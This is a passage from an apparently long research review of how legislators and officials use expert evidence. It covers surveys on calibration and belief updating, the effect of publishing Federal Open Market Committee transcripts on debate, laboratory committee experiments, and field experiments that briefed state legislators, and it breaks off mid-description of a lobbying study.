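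Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether numbers mislead decision makers. In their experiments with national security professionals, those who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. But professionals who made their own estimates became more overconfident when they used numbers, and the effect was strongest among the poorest estimators.

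This suggests that experts should give legislators numbers but be wary of asking for numbers in return, at least without feedback. I would put less weight on the warning about asking for numbers, since the later and much larger survey found similar overconfidence whichever way officials answered. The advice to give numbers also needs a caveat, because making legislators more cautious doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

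However listeners react, numbers also make a claim easier to score, because people can't argue afterwards about what "5 percent" meant, as they can with "remote".

### What legislators know about the bills they vote on

*The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025), by Adam Zelizer, Elizabeth Dorssom and Patricia Kirkland, is more relevant to legislators than research that asks military officers about foreign armies. The three political scientists asked legislators how policy proposals affect public finances, gave them expert research on the subject, and compared their answers with those of a large sample of the public.

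The legislators' beliefs were inaccurate and biased at first, but the research made them more accurate and more consistent with the positions legislators took on the proposals. Legislators were much like everyone else in what they knew beforehand, how much they learned and how well they used it.

Yet by the time legislators voted on bills, they appeared to be acting on accurate beliefs about them. In remarks published in Lincoln University of Missouri's *Dr. Elizabeth Dorssom Co-Authors Study on Lawmakers' Understanding of Public Policy Impacts* (2025), Dorssom credits "institutional structures and legislative processes" more than any special expertise among lawmakers.

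So a legislator's ignorance when a bill is introduced is a poor guide to what they will know when they vote on it. But this doesn't tell us how they learned. Before the vote, legislators may read staff analysis, attend a committee hearing, talk with lobbyists and get advice from party leaders, and any of these could explain the result. Costs are also unusually easy to learn about, because analysts can estimate them in a single figure. Nobody can do the same for the chance of an accident that has never happened, and a process that corrects errors about budgets may not correct errors about that chance.

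### Evidence that offends a party

*Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) found that state and local policymakers in the United States moved their beliefs and policy preferences toward expert evidence whether or not it suited their party. The national survey gave them established expert findings on three policy debates, some chosen to please Republicans and others to please Democrats. The result is evidence against another worry about briefing legislators, that they will accept only the facts that suit their side.

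That is encouraging for anyone who briefs legislators, though officials who move toward the evidence may still hold inaccurate views. Lee also used findings on which experts largely agreed. A legislator who hears about a new technology often has to choose between experts who disagree, and party loyalty can influence that choice more when each side can find an expert it likes.

*More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2017 survey that asked 743 state and local officials about eight facts that divide the parties or that people commonly get wrong, including the extent of voter fraud, whether the world is warming, and whether genetically modified food is safe to eat. Three-quarters of the officials held elected posts, and the others were legislative staff or senior administrators. Members of the public answered the same questions in separate surveys.

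Officials were more accurate than the public on every question, by between 0.09 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most accurate answer. But Republican and Democratic officials were about as far apart as Republicans and Democrats in the public, and further apart on voter fraud. For example, if Democrats in the public score 0.7 on some fact and Republicans 0.5, and officials from each party score 0.1 higher, the officials know more but disagree just as much.

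The biggest gap between officials and the public was on genetically modified food, the only one of the eight questions that concerned a technology's safety. On that question, Democrats had more accurate beliefs than Republicans among the public, but the reverse was true among officials. A legislator's party is therefore an unreliable guide to which technical facts they have wrong, and briefers who rely on polls of the public may prepare for the wrong misunderstanding. The survey dropped "don't know" answers to the food question, so those figures describe only people with an opinion. It also did not ask how sure people were of their beliefs, so it measured accuracy but not calibration.

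Officials knew more than the public here but did no better in the other two comparisons, most likely because of the choice of questions. People who work in government hear about unemployment and federal spending all the time, and they pick up the facts. They don't seem to get better at judging how far to trust their own guesses, or at learning from research on unfamiliar subjects, which for most legislators include new technologies.

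### How officials weigh new evidence

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked more closely at how people change their beliefs in response to evidence. They surveyed 400 people, most of them at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank or at the banks' headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, meaning government program officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or employees of aid organizations.

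Vivalt and Coville asked respondents to spread probabilities over the possible effects of cash payments to families and free school meals on school enrollment, which showed both their best guesses and how sure they were. Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were surer of them, although they said they knew less about the programs. Their expectations for cash payments were in line with what studies had found. As a group they may well have been right, but each of them was too sure of a particular number.

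Respondents then saw invented study results and gave their probabilities again. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how to revise a belief, says how far they should have moved:

new belief = old belief + k × (study result − old belief)

k = (variance of old belief) / (variance of old belief + variance of study result)

Suppose a legislator thinks a safety rule would cut accidents by 20 percent, with a standard deviation (a measure of uncertainty) of 10 points, and a study finds a cut of 40 percent. The legislator should move a fraction k of the way toward the study's result, where k is the variance (the standard deviation squared) of the legislator's estimate divided by the sum of the two variances. If the study's standard deviation is also 10, k is 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5 and the legislator should move to 30 percent. If the study is small and its standard deviation is 20, k is 100/(100 +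 400) = 0.2 and the legislator should move only to 24 percent. A legislator who ignores the study's precision might move to 27 percent in both cases, which is too little for the more precise study and too much for the less precise one.

Vivalt and Coville found signs of this neglect of precision. They also found that people changed their estimates more when results were better than expected than when they were worse. In a simulation of a typical respondent reading six studies, the two biases together produced an estimated effect of 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 under Bayes' rule. The respondent was also too confident, with a range of plausible values 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. Policymakers and researchers didn't differ significantly in either bias.

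The data behind these figures are noisy. A sensible reader's k lies between 0 and 1, but only 55 percent of the measured values fell in that range. The preference for good news was clear in the broader samples but faded when Vivalt and Coville kept only the sensible values. The neglect of precision was statistically significant in one of three versions of the analysis. In another part of the survey, where respondents divided up real money, they did take precision into account. Those who saw wide ranges of uncertainty gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash payments and 5.7 points more to further research.

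The most useful result for a briefer is that people took better account of a study's precision when they saw how many people it included than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval, the range in which the true value plausibly lies. An expert who tells a committee that a safety claim rests on twelve tests may convey its weakness better than one who shows a graph with wide error bars.

The preference for good news is harder to apply to risk. In this experiment, the good news was that a program worked. A legislator who hopes a factory will bring jobs may treat evidence of its safety as good news and play down evidence of danger, while one who has campaigned against it may do the opposite.

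### When the correction is unwelcome

Several US states already offer families small sums to open a college savings account. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2024) worked with the Illinois State Treasurer's Office to test such offers in emails to 734,070 residents. The offers didn't increase participation, and Briscese and List shared this result with US state policymakers.

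They then asked state officials who run these and similar savings programs to predict the result, with a reward for accuracy, and showed the true result to a random part of the group. The officials had been too optimistic. Those who saw the result corrected their beliefs, became less keen on expanding the offers and wanted to spend more on new evaluations, but they also became less enthusiastic about policy experiments in general. A sample of the public, which had been even more optimistic, didn't lose enthusiasm for experiments but trusted the government agencies involved less.

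Legislators briefed on a disappointing safety test may likewise accept the result but become less willing to pay for the next test. It isn't clear why the officials reacted this way. They may dislike having their programs evaluated, or they may have doubted the study. In a May 2026 plan for a follow-up under the same title, Briscese and List (2026) propose to distinguish between these explanations by telling some policymakers how reliable the study's methods are.

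### Answers given in confidence

Few of the people in any of these surveys sit in a national parliament, and the questions come no closer to a catastrophic technology than the safety of genetically modified food. The surveys also don't test the difference between private briefings and public hearings, because none of the researchers varied whether people received the information, or gave their answers, in public.

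The survey respondents were in much the same position as a legislator in a closed briefing. Friedman kept participants anonymous, and Lee and colleagues promised theirs confidentiality, so respondents had no voters watching and nothing to lose by admitting ignorance. Friedman's officials were still badly overconfident. Privacy may make experts more candid, as the theory predicts for some of them, but it doesn't seem to make the officials they brief less overconfident.

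An audience could make some legislators study harder before speaking on the record and make others feel they had to sound sure. Friedman's survey could quickly show which effect is stronger, since scoring a class and giving feedback took about twenty minutes. A legislature's training program could give the survey to new members, tell a random half that it will publish their estimates under their names, and compare the two groups' scores.

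## What happens to discussion when a closed meeting is opened

The closest thing to a comparison of closed and open meetings happened by accident in 1993, when the officials who set US interest rates learned that the public would eventually read what they said in their private meetings.

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks take part in its meetings, which are held about eight times a year. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Representative Henry Gonzalez, Fed chairman Alan Greenspan disclosed that staff had typed up the recordings and kept the text. The Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts five years after each meeting and soon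 extended the policy to future meetings.

Greenspan had argued against publication, telling the House Banking Committee that Fed policymakers needed to test half-formed ideas on one another and that without privacy the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Experts who prefer to brief legislators in private can make much the same argument. The old transcripts let researchers test it, because they record what members said when they thought no outsider would read it. But the change was milder than a move to public hearings would have been, because the meetings stayed closed to the press and members knew their remarks would stay private for five years.

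### Counting dissent

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, asked whether publication made members less willing to disagree with Greenspan. In the policy part of each meeting, Greenspan proposed an interest rate and then heard from everyone else. Meade used the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 to score each member −1 if they wanted a lower rate than Greenspan proposed, 0 if they agreed and 1 if they wanted a higher one. Members voiced less disagreement after 1993, even after Meade and Stasavage controlled for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts.

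The Fed had published votes all along, so publishing transcripts should have changed what members said but not how they voted, and that is what happened. Members also became less likely to object during the discussion and then vote for the proposal. In private, a member could raise a doubt, lose the argument and support the decision, but someone reading a transcript might see that as inconsistent.

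Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) study meetings from 1970 to 2008 in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*. Before the change, governors disagreed with the chair's proposal in 29 percent of their recommendations. Afterwards the figure was about 10 percentage points lower, while the fall among regional presidents was less than half as large.

The loss of dissent may have changed few interest rate decisions. According to *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025), the chair's preferred change passes almost one-for-one into the final decision. But a legislator who wants to know how uncertain experts are needs to hear their disagreements even when they don't affect the outcome. Formal votes record only some of this disagreement. Between 1970 and 2008, 22 percent of the recommendations that members voiced differed from the final decision, while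 only 7 percent of formal votes were dissents.

Gardner and Woolley doubt that the transcripts caused the fall in disagreement. There was little disagreement with Greenspan to begin with, and the drop was small. Members who joined in those years were more moderate, and Greenspan himself may have been seeking more agreement. A before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the effects of these changes from the effect of publication.

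### Topics and preparation

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for both benefits and harms from transparency. Members who know that outsiders will judge them may prepare harder (a "discipline" effect) as well as conform more, and counting dissents can detect only the conformity.

Hansen and colleagues used a topic model, a statistical method that sorts text without predefined topics. The model treats a topic as a list of weighted words, and each statement as a mixture of topics. If one list gives high weight to "price" and "inflation", and another to "export" and "dollar", a remark about the cost of imports might be 70 percent the first topic and 30 percent the second. The computer searches for the lists and mixtures that best account for which words occur together. The researchers settled on 40 topics and used the ones that best predicted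 dissent to compare each member's mix of topics with that of the rest of the committee.

Topics change with the economy, whether or not anyone publishes a transcript. After 1993 the Fed also began lightly editing members' words, which could have removed short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members with different amounts of experience. Newcomers have more to gain from impressing outsiders, because outsiders know less about them, so publication should affect them more. In simplified form, the estimate is

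effect = (newcomers after − newcomers before) − (veterans after − veterans before)

Comparing newcomers with longer-serving colleagues cancels out any effect that a recession or a change of editing policy has on everyone equally. The table gives the average change for all members and the extra change for a newcomer compared with a colleague who has 20 more years at the Fed, both as percentages of the average before November 1993.

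| | Economic discussion, all members | Economic discussion, newcomers' extra change | Policy discussion, all members | Policy discussion, newcomers' extra change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +10 | no clear change | +30 | no clear change |
| Separate statements | no clear change | no clear change | −16 | −34 |
| Questions asked | no clear change | no clear change | −29 | −52 |
| Numbers quoted | +53 | +48 | +45 | +78 |

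In the economic discussion, members present their reading of the economy, which they have had weeks to prepare. After 1993, newcomers cited more figures and covered a wider range of topics in this discussion, relative to veterans. In the policy discussion, which began with Greenspan's proposal, newcomers asked fewer questions, kept to a narrower range of topics and became less likely to use the language of dissent. Publication therefore seems to have made newcomers better prepared for the economic discussion and more conformist in the policy discussion. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a made-up change date of October 1990, they found almost no effect, which suggests that newcomers and veterans were not already diverging.

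To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured members' influence with a method adapted from the ranking of web pages, where a page counts as important if important pages link to it. A member counts as influential if colleagues, especially influential ones, later talk about the topics that member raised. After 1993, newcomers' influence within a meeting rose 2 to 7 percent relative to veterans', depending on the measure of similarity, and their influence on the next meeting also rose. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity.

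That is reasonable evidence that newcomers had more to contribute, but it does not show that their contributions were right. A newcomer who correctly guessed what Greenspan wanted to discuss would also score as influential. Guessing probably does not explain the whole effect, though, because newcomers' prepared remarks covered a wider range of topics.

### The language of reasoning

Gardner and Woolley asked instead how often members gave reasons. They built a dictionary of words and phrases that people use when reasoning, and counted the sentences containing at least one of them in every transcript from 1978 to 2007. The share of such sentences rose from 14.3 percent before the change to 18.6 percent after it, which at first sight suggests that publication made members reason more.

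But the rise began almost exactly when Greenspan became chairman in August 1987, six years before anyone knew about the transcripts. *The effect of "sunshine" on policy deliberation*, Woolley and Gardner's full analysis from 2017, controls for the chair, economic conditions and other features of each meeting. With those controls, publication had no separate effect on reasoning. Informal language fell when publication began, but the effect mostly wore off.

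These studies disagree largely because they measured different things. Meade and Stasavage counted objections, Hansen and colleagues measured the content of speeches, and Woolley and Gardner counted signs of argument. A member who reads out a well-prepared case for the chairman's proposal adds no objections, may add variety to the content and shows many signs of argument. A committee whose meetings are opened could therefore voice less dissent, prepare more and use as much reasoning language as before.

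Meade and Stasavage compared the whole committee before and after 1993, while Hansen and colleagues compared how newcomers and veterans changed. When they used Meade and Stasavage's coding of dissent in their comparison, newcomers did not change significantly more than veterans. Publication may have made everyone more cautious, which a comparison between members would miss, or something else may have changed in the same years. The evidence for conformity is weaker than Meade and Stasavage's 2008 result alone suggests, although two other measures of the policy discussion, topics and questions, support it.

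In *How Much Information Should Central Banks Share?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Egesdal, Gill and Rotemberg describe comparing the language of the Fed's meetings with the summaries it had always published. After the change, members talked more like the summaries. A few words accounted for most of the shift. Members used "growth", "market" and "inflation" more and "think" much less. The drop in "think" is a small finding that bears directly on how experts express uncertainty.

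People often say "I think" to mark a claim as an opinion, so the drop in its use may mean that members became less willing to flag their doubts. But editors also tend to cut the phrase. Egesdal and colleagues reject a change in transcription as the explanation, while Hansen and colleagues see the Fed's new editing policy as a real problem for simple word counts. Hansen's team could not check this with their own model because they had removed "think" from its vocabulary as too common to be informative.

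### Whether the advice got better

More preparation and less dissent could leave a committee's advice better or worse. Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate the chance that each member recommended the right policy. In their model, the economy needs either tighter or looser money. Each member sees an imperfect signal of which it is, and recommends tightening if

Pr(boom) > π

where π is that member's personal threshold. Members who especially dislike tightening by mistake have a high π. Members also care about looking like experts, which can move the point at which they switch.

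Suppose a governor recommends tighter money only when the chance of a boom exceeds 70 percent, and currently puts that chance at 60 percent. In private, the governor recommends looser money, and will be wrong 60 percent of the time in such cases. If publication makes the governor act as if the threshold were 50 percent, the governor recommends tightening and will be wrong 40 percent of the time. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that this was the main effect of publication. Members suppressed their leanings to look competent and unbiased, and the benefit outweighed the harm from conformity.

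Overall, publication raised the chance of a correct recommendation. It helped in recessions and hurt in booms, so someone who feared inflation much more than unemployment might have preferred secrecy. The result depends heavily on the model, because nobody can observe the right interest rate for a given month, and Iaryczower and colleagues had to infer it from the members' recommendations and the economic data.

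The theory covered earlier predicts that members might move the real argument to an earlier, unrecorded conversation. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, said that Greenspan visited governors in their offices in the week before a meeting. Governors, unlike regional presidents, work in the same complex as the chairman, so they could settle disagreements beforehand more easily, and disagreement fell more among governors. That fits the prediction, but it also fits Iaryczower and colleagues' estimate that the typical governor cares more about reputation. Hansen and colleagues' results became stronger when they looked at presidents alone, so private talks with Greenspan probably don't explain those results.

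### A committee with a known right answer

In a laboratory, researchers know the right answer and can check a group's decision against it. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, report an experiment with 132 students in Zurich. Each group of three had two committee members and an observer. A computer chose a blue or a red jar with equal probability, and the committee had to say which. The committee's answer was red only if both members voted for red, and otherwise it was blue.

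Each member had a 25 percent chance of being well informed, which meant seeing a ball that matched the jar. The rest saw a ball drawn from the jar, which matched 55 percent of the time. Members told each other their ball's colour, chatted online for 90 seconds and voted. The observer then estimated the chance that each member was well informed. The observer earned money for accurate estimates, under a rule much like the Brier score, and members earned money for high ones. Members therefore had a financial reason to look well informed, but gained nothing directly from a correct decision.

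Some observers saw only the group's decision, some also saw each member's vote, and some saw the votes, the messages and the chat. The table shows the percentage of wrong decisions.

| What the observer saw | Jar was blue | Jar was red | All decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 28 | 26 | 27 |
| Decision and votes | 16 | 46 | 31 |
| Everything | 16 | 51 | 33 |

The six-point difference in the last column, between full secrecy and full openness, is small enough to be chance. The difference between the two jars is much clearer. When observed, poorly informed members often stuck with the colour they had first announced, because changing their minds would reveal how little they knew. When two members stuck to different colours, the answer was blue by default.

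If blue stands for leaving a technology alone and red for restricting it, committees working in secret failed to restrict 26 percent of the dangerous technologies, and those in full view failed to restrict 51 percent. But committees in full view also restricted fewer of the safe ones, 16 percent instead of 28. If the default were a ban that took both votes to lift, committees in full view would instead restrict more technologies, both dangerous and safe.

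Openness also made members less likely to tell each other how well informed they were, and less truthful when they did. In secret, 92 percent said whether they were well informed, and nearly all told the truth. When the observer could read the chat, only half did so, and 51 percent of those who claimed to be well informed were lying. The claim was still informative, since it raised the chance that the speaker was well informed from 25 percent to 49 percent.

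Fehrler and Hughes expected that publishing members' votes but keeping their discussion private would do no harm, since members could still talk freely. But 19 percent of well-informed members lied to their partners about the colour of their ball. They would vote correctly whatever their partner did, and some apparently wanted to be the only one who was right. Meeting in private may therefore not be enough to make experts share what they know if their panel later publishes each member's conclusion and they are competing for reputation.

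The experiment could show the harms of openness but not the main benefit that Hansen and colleagues found at the Fed, because students could not get a better signal by preparing harder. Real experts can learn more by preparing, which is a reason to expect openness to do less harm to a well-run panel than it did in Zurich.

### What the audience is known to think

Legislators at a hearing are also on the record, which may change how they think. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested how people reason when they expect to justify their views. They asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some believed their answers were confidential, while others expected to defend them to a liberal, a conservative, or someone whose views they did not know. Half wrote down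 their thoughts before stating a position, and half afterwards.

Trained scorers rated the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only one side scored 1, someone who recognised two competing considerations scored 3, and someone who worked out how they related scored 5 or more.

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
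|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People's thinking was most complex when they had not yet taken a position and did not know the listener's views. Those who knew the listener's politics tended to shift their stated opinions toward the listener's views. People who had already taken a position put their effort into defending it, and their thinking was simpler than if they had not expected to be questioned.

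A legislator can think in complex ways about a reactor, weighing several considerations, and still misjudge the chance of an accident. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite two studies in which having to answer for their judgments improved people's calibration, and others in which it made people cling to failing projects or pay attention to irrelevant information. Social pressure can affect professionals too. In a simulated meeting of advertising agency staff reported in *Do the Right Thing*, accountable managers sometimes emphasised information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

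In an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people know in advance that they will answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they are under no pressure to justify what they have already said. Tetlock also warned against simply extrapolating from laboratory findings to politicians, who are much better than ordinary people at managing impressions.

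These conditions may explain the split that Hansen and colleagues found at the Fed. Members prepared their economic remarks for people who would read them five years later and whose opinions they could not know. In the policy discussion, they spoke after Greenspan had announced what he wanted. No researcher designed the Fed's meetings to test this explanation, but it suggests that briefings of any kind might improve if members wrote down their own estimates before the chair or the party's spokesperson gave a view.

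Legislators at a public hearing usually know from polls what voters think and have often already taken a side, which makes grandstanding easier than reconsidering. The exception is a technology too new for voters or parties to have a view on. If hearings ever make legislators think harder, this is most likely to happen early, before anyone has introduced a bill.

### From central bankers to legislators

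Fed members receive staff forecasts and regional reports before each meeting and discuss the same subject eight times a year with much the same colleagues. When publication gave them a reason to prepare, they had the data and training to do it well. A legislator who hears about gene editing on Tuesday and port security on Wednesday may have the same reason to prepare but much less ability. The Fed's gains in preparation are therefore more relevant to the experts who testify than to the legislators who question them. A scientist who knows that colleagues will read the testimony has good reason to check the figures first.

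Legislators probably share the pressure to conform, because it doesn't depend on expertise. Another of Iaryczower and colleagues' findings applies to them even more closely. After 1993, regional presidents paid more attention to unemployment in their own districts when recommending a national interest rate. The median president wanted a rate 0.14 points above the chosen one when district unemployment was 3 points below the national average, and 0.14 points below it when district unemployment was about 3 points above. In the model, larger differences between regions increased errors after publication but made no difference before it. Unlike regional presidents, legislators face voters, so a public discussion of a factory's safety gives them a stronger reason to speak for the district where it stands.

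Delaying publication may limit the damage to discussion. Woolley and Gardner think that a five-year delay was enough to protect the Fed's discussions, and the Bank of England chose eight years when it began to publish its own transcripts. A live hearing has no delay, so the Fed's experience is better evidence about the delayed transcripts suggested earlier than about opening a briefing to the press.

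## Field experiments that sent briefings to legislators

Field experiments come closer to a real briefing than surveys, which measure what officials believe when a researcher asks them. In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose which working legislators will receive information, then observe what those legislators do. Randomizing matters because legislators normally choose their own briefings. Members who agree to meet a scientist about reactor safety probably cared about it already, so researchers would learn little about the meeting's effect by comparing them with members who declined.

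### One page and fifteen minutes

In 2015 Adam Zelizer, then a doctoral student at Columbia University, worked as an unpaid intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of members in an unnamed Southern state legislature. He briefed 76 of the lower house's 99 members one at a time (Zelizer 2018, *Legislating while Learning*). He prepared material on 16 bills affecting veterans and picked four at random for each member. Each member was therefore in the briefed group for four bills and in the comparison group for the other 12.

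Members received a one-page report on each bill and about 15 minutes of discussion. One bill concerned a state scholarship that stopped paying after a set number of course credits. Students training to be military officers take extra courses, so they could lose up to two semesters of support. The report explained the rule, the proposed exemption and the cost of more than $200,000 a year. Every report named the bill's sponsors. Zelizer did not discuss what other politicians or interest groups wanted, and told members that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

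Members cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they had discussed with him and 8.1 percent of those they had not. After adjusting for differences between bills and between members, the effect was 5.0 percentage points, with a standard error (a measure of how much the estimate could vary by chance) of 1.7. That is about one extra cosponsor for every 20 discussions.

The briefings probably taught members something about the bills' content, rather than only reminding them that the bills existed. A reminder should have made little difference to bills that reached a floor vote, because every member hears about those, but the effect was 5.8 points for those bills and 5.2 for the rest.

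That doesn't mean their beliefs became more accurate. In Zelizer's model of cosponsorship, a member's expected satisfaction with a bill is

satisfaction = −(expected position − preferred position)² − variance

where positions run from 0 to 1 and the variance measures the member's uncertainty about what the bill does. Suppose a member prefers 0.5 and thinks the bill could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The expected position is 0.5 and the variance is 0.083, so satisfaction is −0.083. If the member cosponsors only above −0.05, the answer is no. A briefing that convinces the member that the bill lies between 0.4 and 0.6 cuts the variance to 0.003, and the member signs. But the member would also sign if the bill really lay at 0.9 and the briefer had been wrong. Better knowledge and overconfidence both raise support in this model, and a count of cosponsors can't distinguish them.

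One bill provides a better test because the briefings covered a serious drafting error in it. Zelizer's percentages imply that 13 of the 21 members briefed on it became cosponsors, compared with 43 of the other 55. On the floor, 16 of the 21 voted for it, compared with 51 of the 55. Members therefore seem to have responded to the content of the briefings rather than simply supporting whatever he brought to their attention.

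One reason for caution is that Zelizer singled out this bill after seeing the results, and the numbers are small. Another is that the sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so some briefed members may have withheld support because of a fault that no longer existed. An accurate briefing can be misleading a month later, and someone then has to tell the members who heard it.

The briefings mostly influenced members who already tended to cosponsor the same sponsor's bills. Among members who had cosponsored that sponsor's bills at an average rate, 10.7 percent cosponsored the bill after a briefing, compared with 5.1 percent without one. The briefing made little difference among members who rarely cosponsored the sponsor's bills. They may have distrusted the information, or believed it and still disliked the bill.

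### What office mates pass on

Most members of this legislature shared office suites, so information from one member's briefing could reach another. Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016 with 81 members and 16 new bills, and combined the data from both years to compare members who had a briefing, members whose office mate had one, and members for whom both were true.

| Who received the briefing | Rise in cosponsorship (points) | Standard error |
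|---|---|---|
| The member only | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| The office mate only | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Both | 11.8 | 2.9 |

The effect on office mates was 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor and 0.3 for bills that died in committee, which suggests that members ask a colleague when they have to decide. On these figures, the indirect effect was 79 percent of the direct one. Zelizer put it at about 60 percent when discussing the published version, *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022). The evidence is weaker than the combined figures suggest, because the 2015 data alone show no indirect effect (0.0, with a standard error of 1.9).

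In the same podcast, the political scientist Christian Fong described a similar pattern in the US Congress. When a member joined a committee midsession, colleagues who often cosponsored that member's bills voted with the new committee member about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. The committee seats weren't assigned at random, but studying midsession appointments avoids the upheaval that follows an election.

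If information spreads this way, briefings, good or bad, influence more members than attend them. The office mate hears the claim secondhand and can't question the expert. The "both" row may also point to a calibration problem. Two members who receive the same page have the same evidence, so hearing it again from a colleague shouldn't by itself make either much surer. Yet the effect of both briefings together was larger than the sum of the separate effects, 8.0 points. Members may have understood the bill better after talking it over, as Zelizer's account would suggest, or they may have counted the same evidence twice.

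### The same facts from a staffer and an advocate

The 2016 experiment also tested whether it matters who does the briefing. *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023) describes it as the first of four experiments in two legislatures. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer randomly assigned 29 members to a staffer from the Veterans Caucus, 24 to a citizen advocate and 28 to neither. Each briefed member heard about four bills chosen at random from 16. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature, attended caucus meetings and interviewed members on a public-access television show. Both briefers visited members in their offices and gave the same policy information.

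Members publicly supported 26.7 percent of the bills the staffer briefed them on, 13.5 percent of those the advocate covered and 16.3 percent of those in the control group. The staffer's apparent lead of more than 10 points over the control group is mostly due to chance, because two bills that were popular anyway came up unusually often in the staffer's random selection.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose 70 percent of members will cosponsor a popular bill and 10 percent an ordinary one, whatever anyone tells them. If the popular bill makes up 10 percent of the cases in the control group, overall support there is 16 percent. If it makes up 25 percent of the staffer's cases, support in that group is 25 percent. The staffer would appear to have raised support by 9 points, even though nobody changed their mind.

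Camp and colleagues corrected for this by comparing briefed and unbriefed members on the same bill. The staffer's estimated effect fell to 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1 and a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 10. Chance alone would produce an estimate this far from zero about one time in five, so the 2016 experiment by itself does not show that the staffer had any effect. But it is consistent with the much more precise 2015 result of 5.0 points, and the two together make it unlikely that the staffer's briefings had no effect.

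The evidence that the staffer did better than the advocate is weaker. The advocate's adjusted effect was −1.2 points, 5.2 points below the staffer's, and the standard error of that gap is roughly 3.7 if the two estimates are independent. Zelizer's reanalysis of the experiment, which allowed for briefings that reached office mates, put the staffer's effect at 4.4 points and the advocate's at 0.7, a smaller gap. Camp and colleagues conclude that nonpartisan staff may be more credible than outside advocates, which is reasonable as a tentative conclusion.

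The comparison also involved only one staffer and one advocate. The staffer was Zelizer, who had designed the research, knew the material and had briefed many of the same members a year earlier. The advocate had no such history of briefing them. Any of these differences, or the difference in neutrality, could explain a gap between their results.

If members did discount the advocate, they were behaving like the sensible listeners in the theory of cheap talk, who ignore a speaker with an obvious interest. But the advocate gave the same facts about current law and costs as the staffer, and anyone could check them. A member who ignored those facts because of their source lost accurate information. Discounting a briefer protects legislators only when they can't check the briefer's claims.

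### Lobbyists by email

The other three experiments took place between 2016 and 2018 in a Northern state with a full-time, well-paid legislature. In the first, a lobbyist for a private college emailed members a one-page report on one of two budget items, student aid or building grants, and asked them to support it on Twitter. The report on building grants gave the program's legal basis, said that only half of the previous year's applications had received money, and claimed that the program had helped create 10,000 jobs. Members in the control group got the request without the report. The following year the same lobbyist tried again by both email and post. In the last experiment, the president of a trade association for colleges emailed half the members about student aid and did not email the other half.

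| Experiment | Briefer and channel | Support, control group (%) | Support, briefed group (%) | Adjusted effect (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caucus staffer, in person | 16.3 | 26.7 | +4.0 | 3.1 |
| 1 | Citizen advocate, in person | 16.3 | 13.5 | −1.2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | College lobbyist, email | 2.9 | 1.4 | −1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | College lobbyist, email and post | 3.4 | 2.4 | −0.9 | 1.7 |
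| 4 | Association president, email | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

None of the emails had a detectable effect, and members who received the report in both years tweeted no more than those who never got it. The second and third experiments make a large effect unlikely, since even the favorable end of the second experiment's confidence interval is a gain of only about 1 point. The fourth provides almost no evidence, because no member in either group tweeted. Dozens of colleges were also lobbying on the same issue that year, so one more email may have made little difference.

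The table as a whole doesn't prove that staff persuade legislators and lobbyists don't, because the emails differed from the staffer's visits in the briefer, the channel, the legislature, the subject and the action requested. Only the first experiment held the other factors constant. Members might also have believed the lobbyist without saying so, since publicly supporting a budget item is riskier than believing a fact.

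### Lunch, dinner and questions from colleagues

One lobbying experiment did find a large effect, but the information didn't cause it. For *Social Lobbying*, Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022) worked with a California lobbying firm that randomly divided state legislators into thirds. The firm asked one third for a meeting in their Capitol offices, asked another third for a meeting in a local restaurant and did not contact the rest. In both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or a staff member to support a policy and to post that support on social media.

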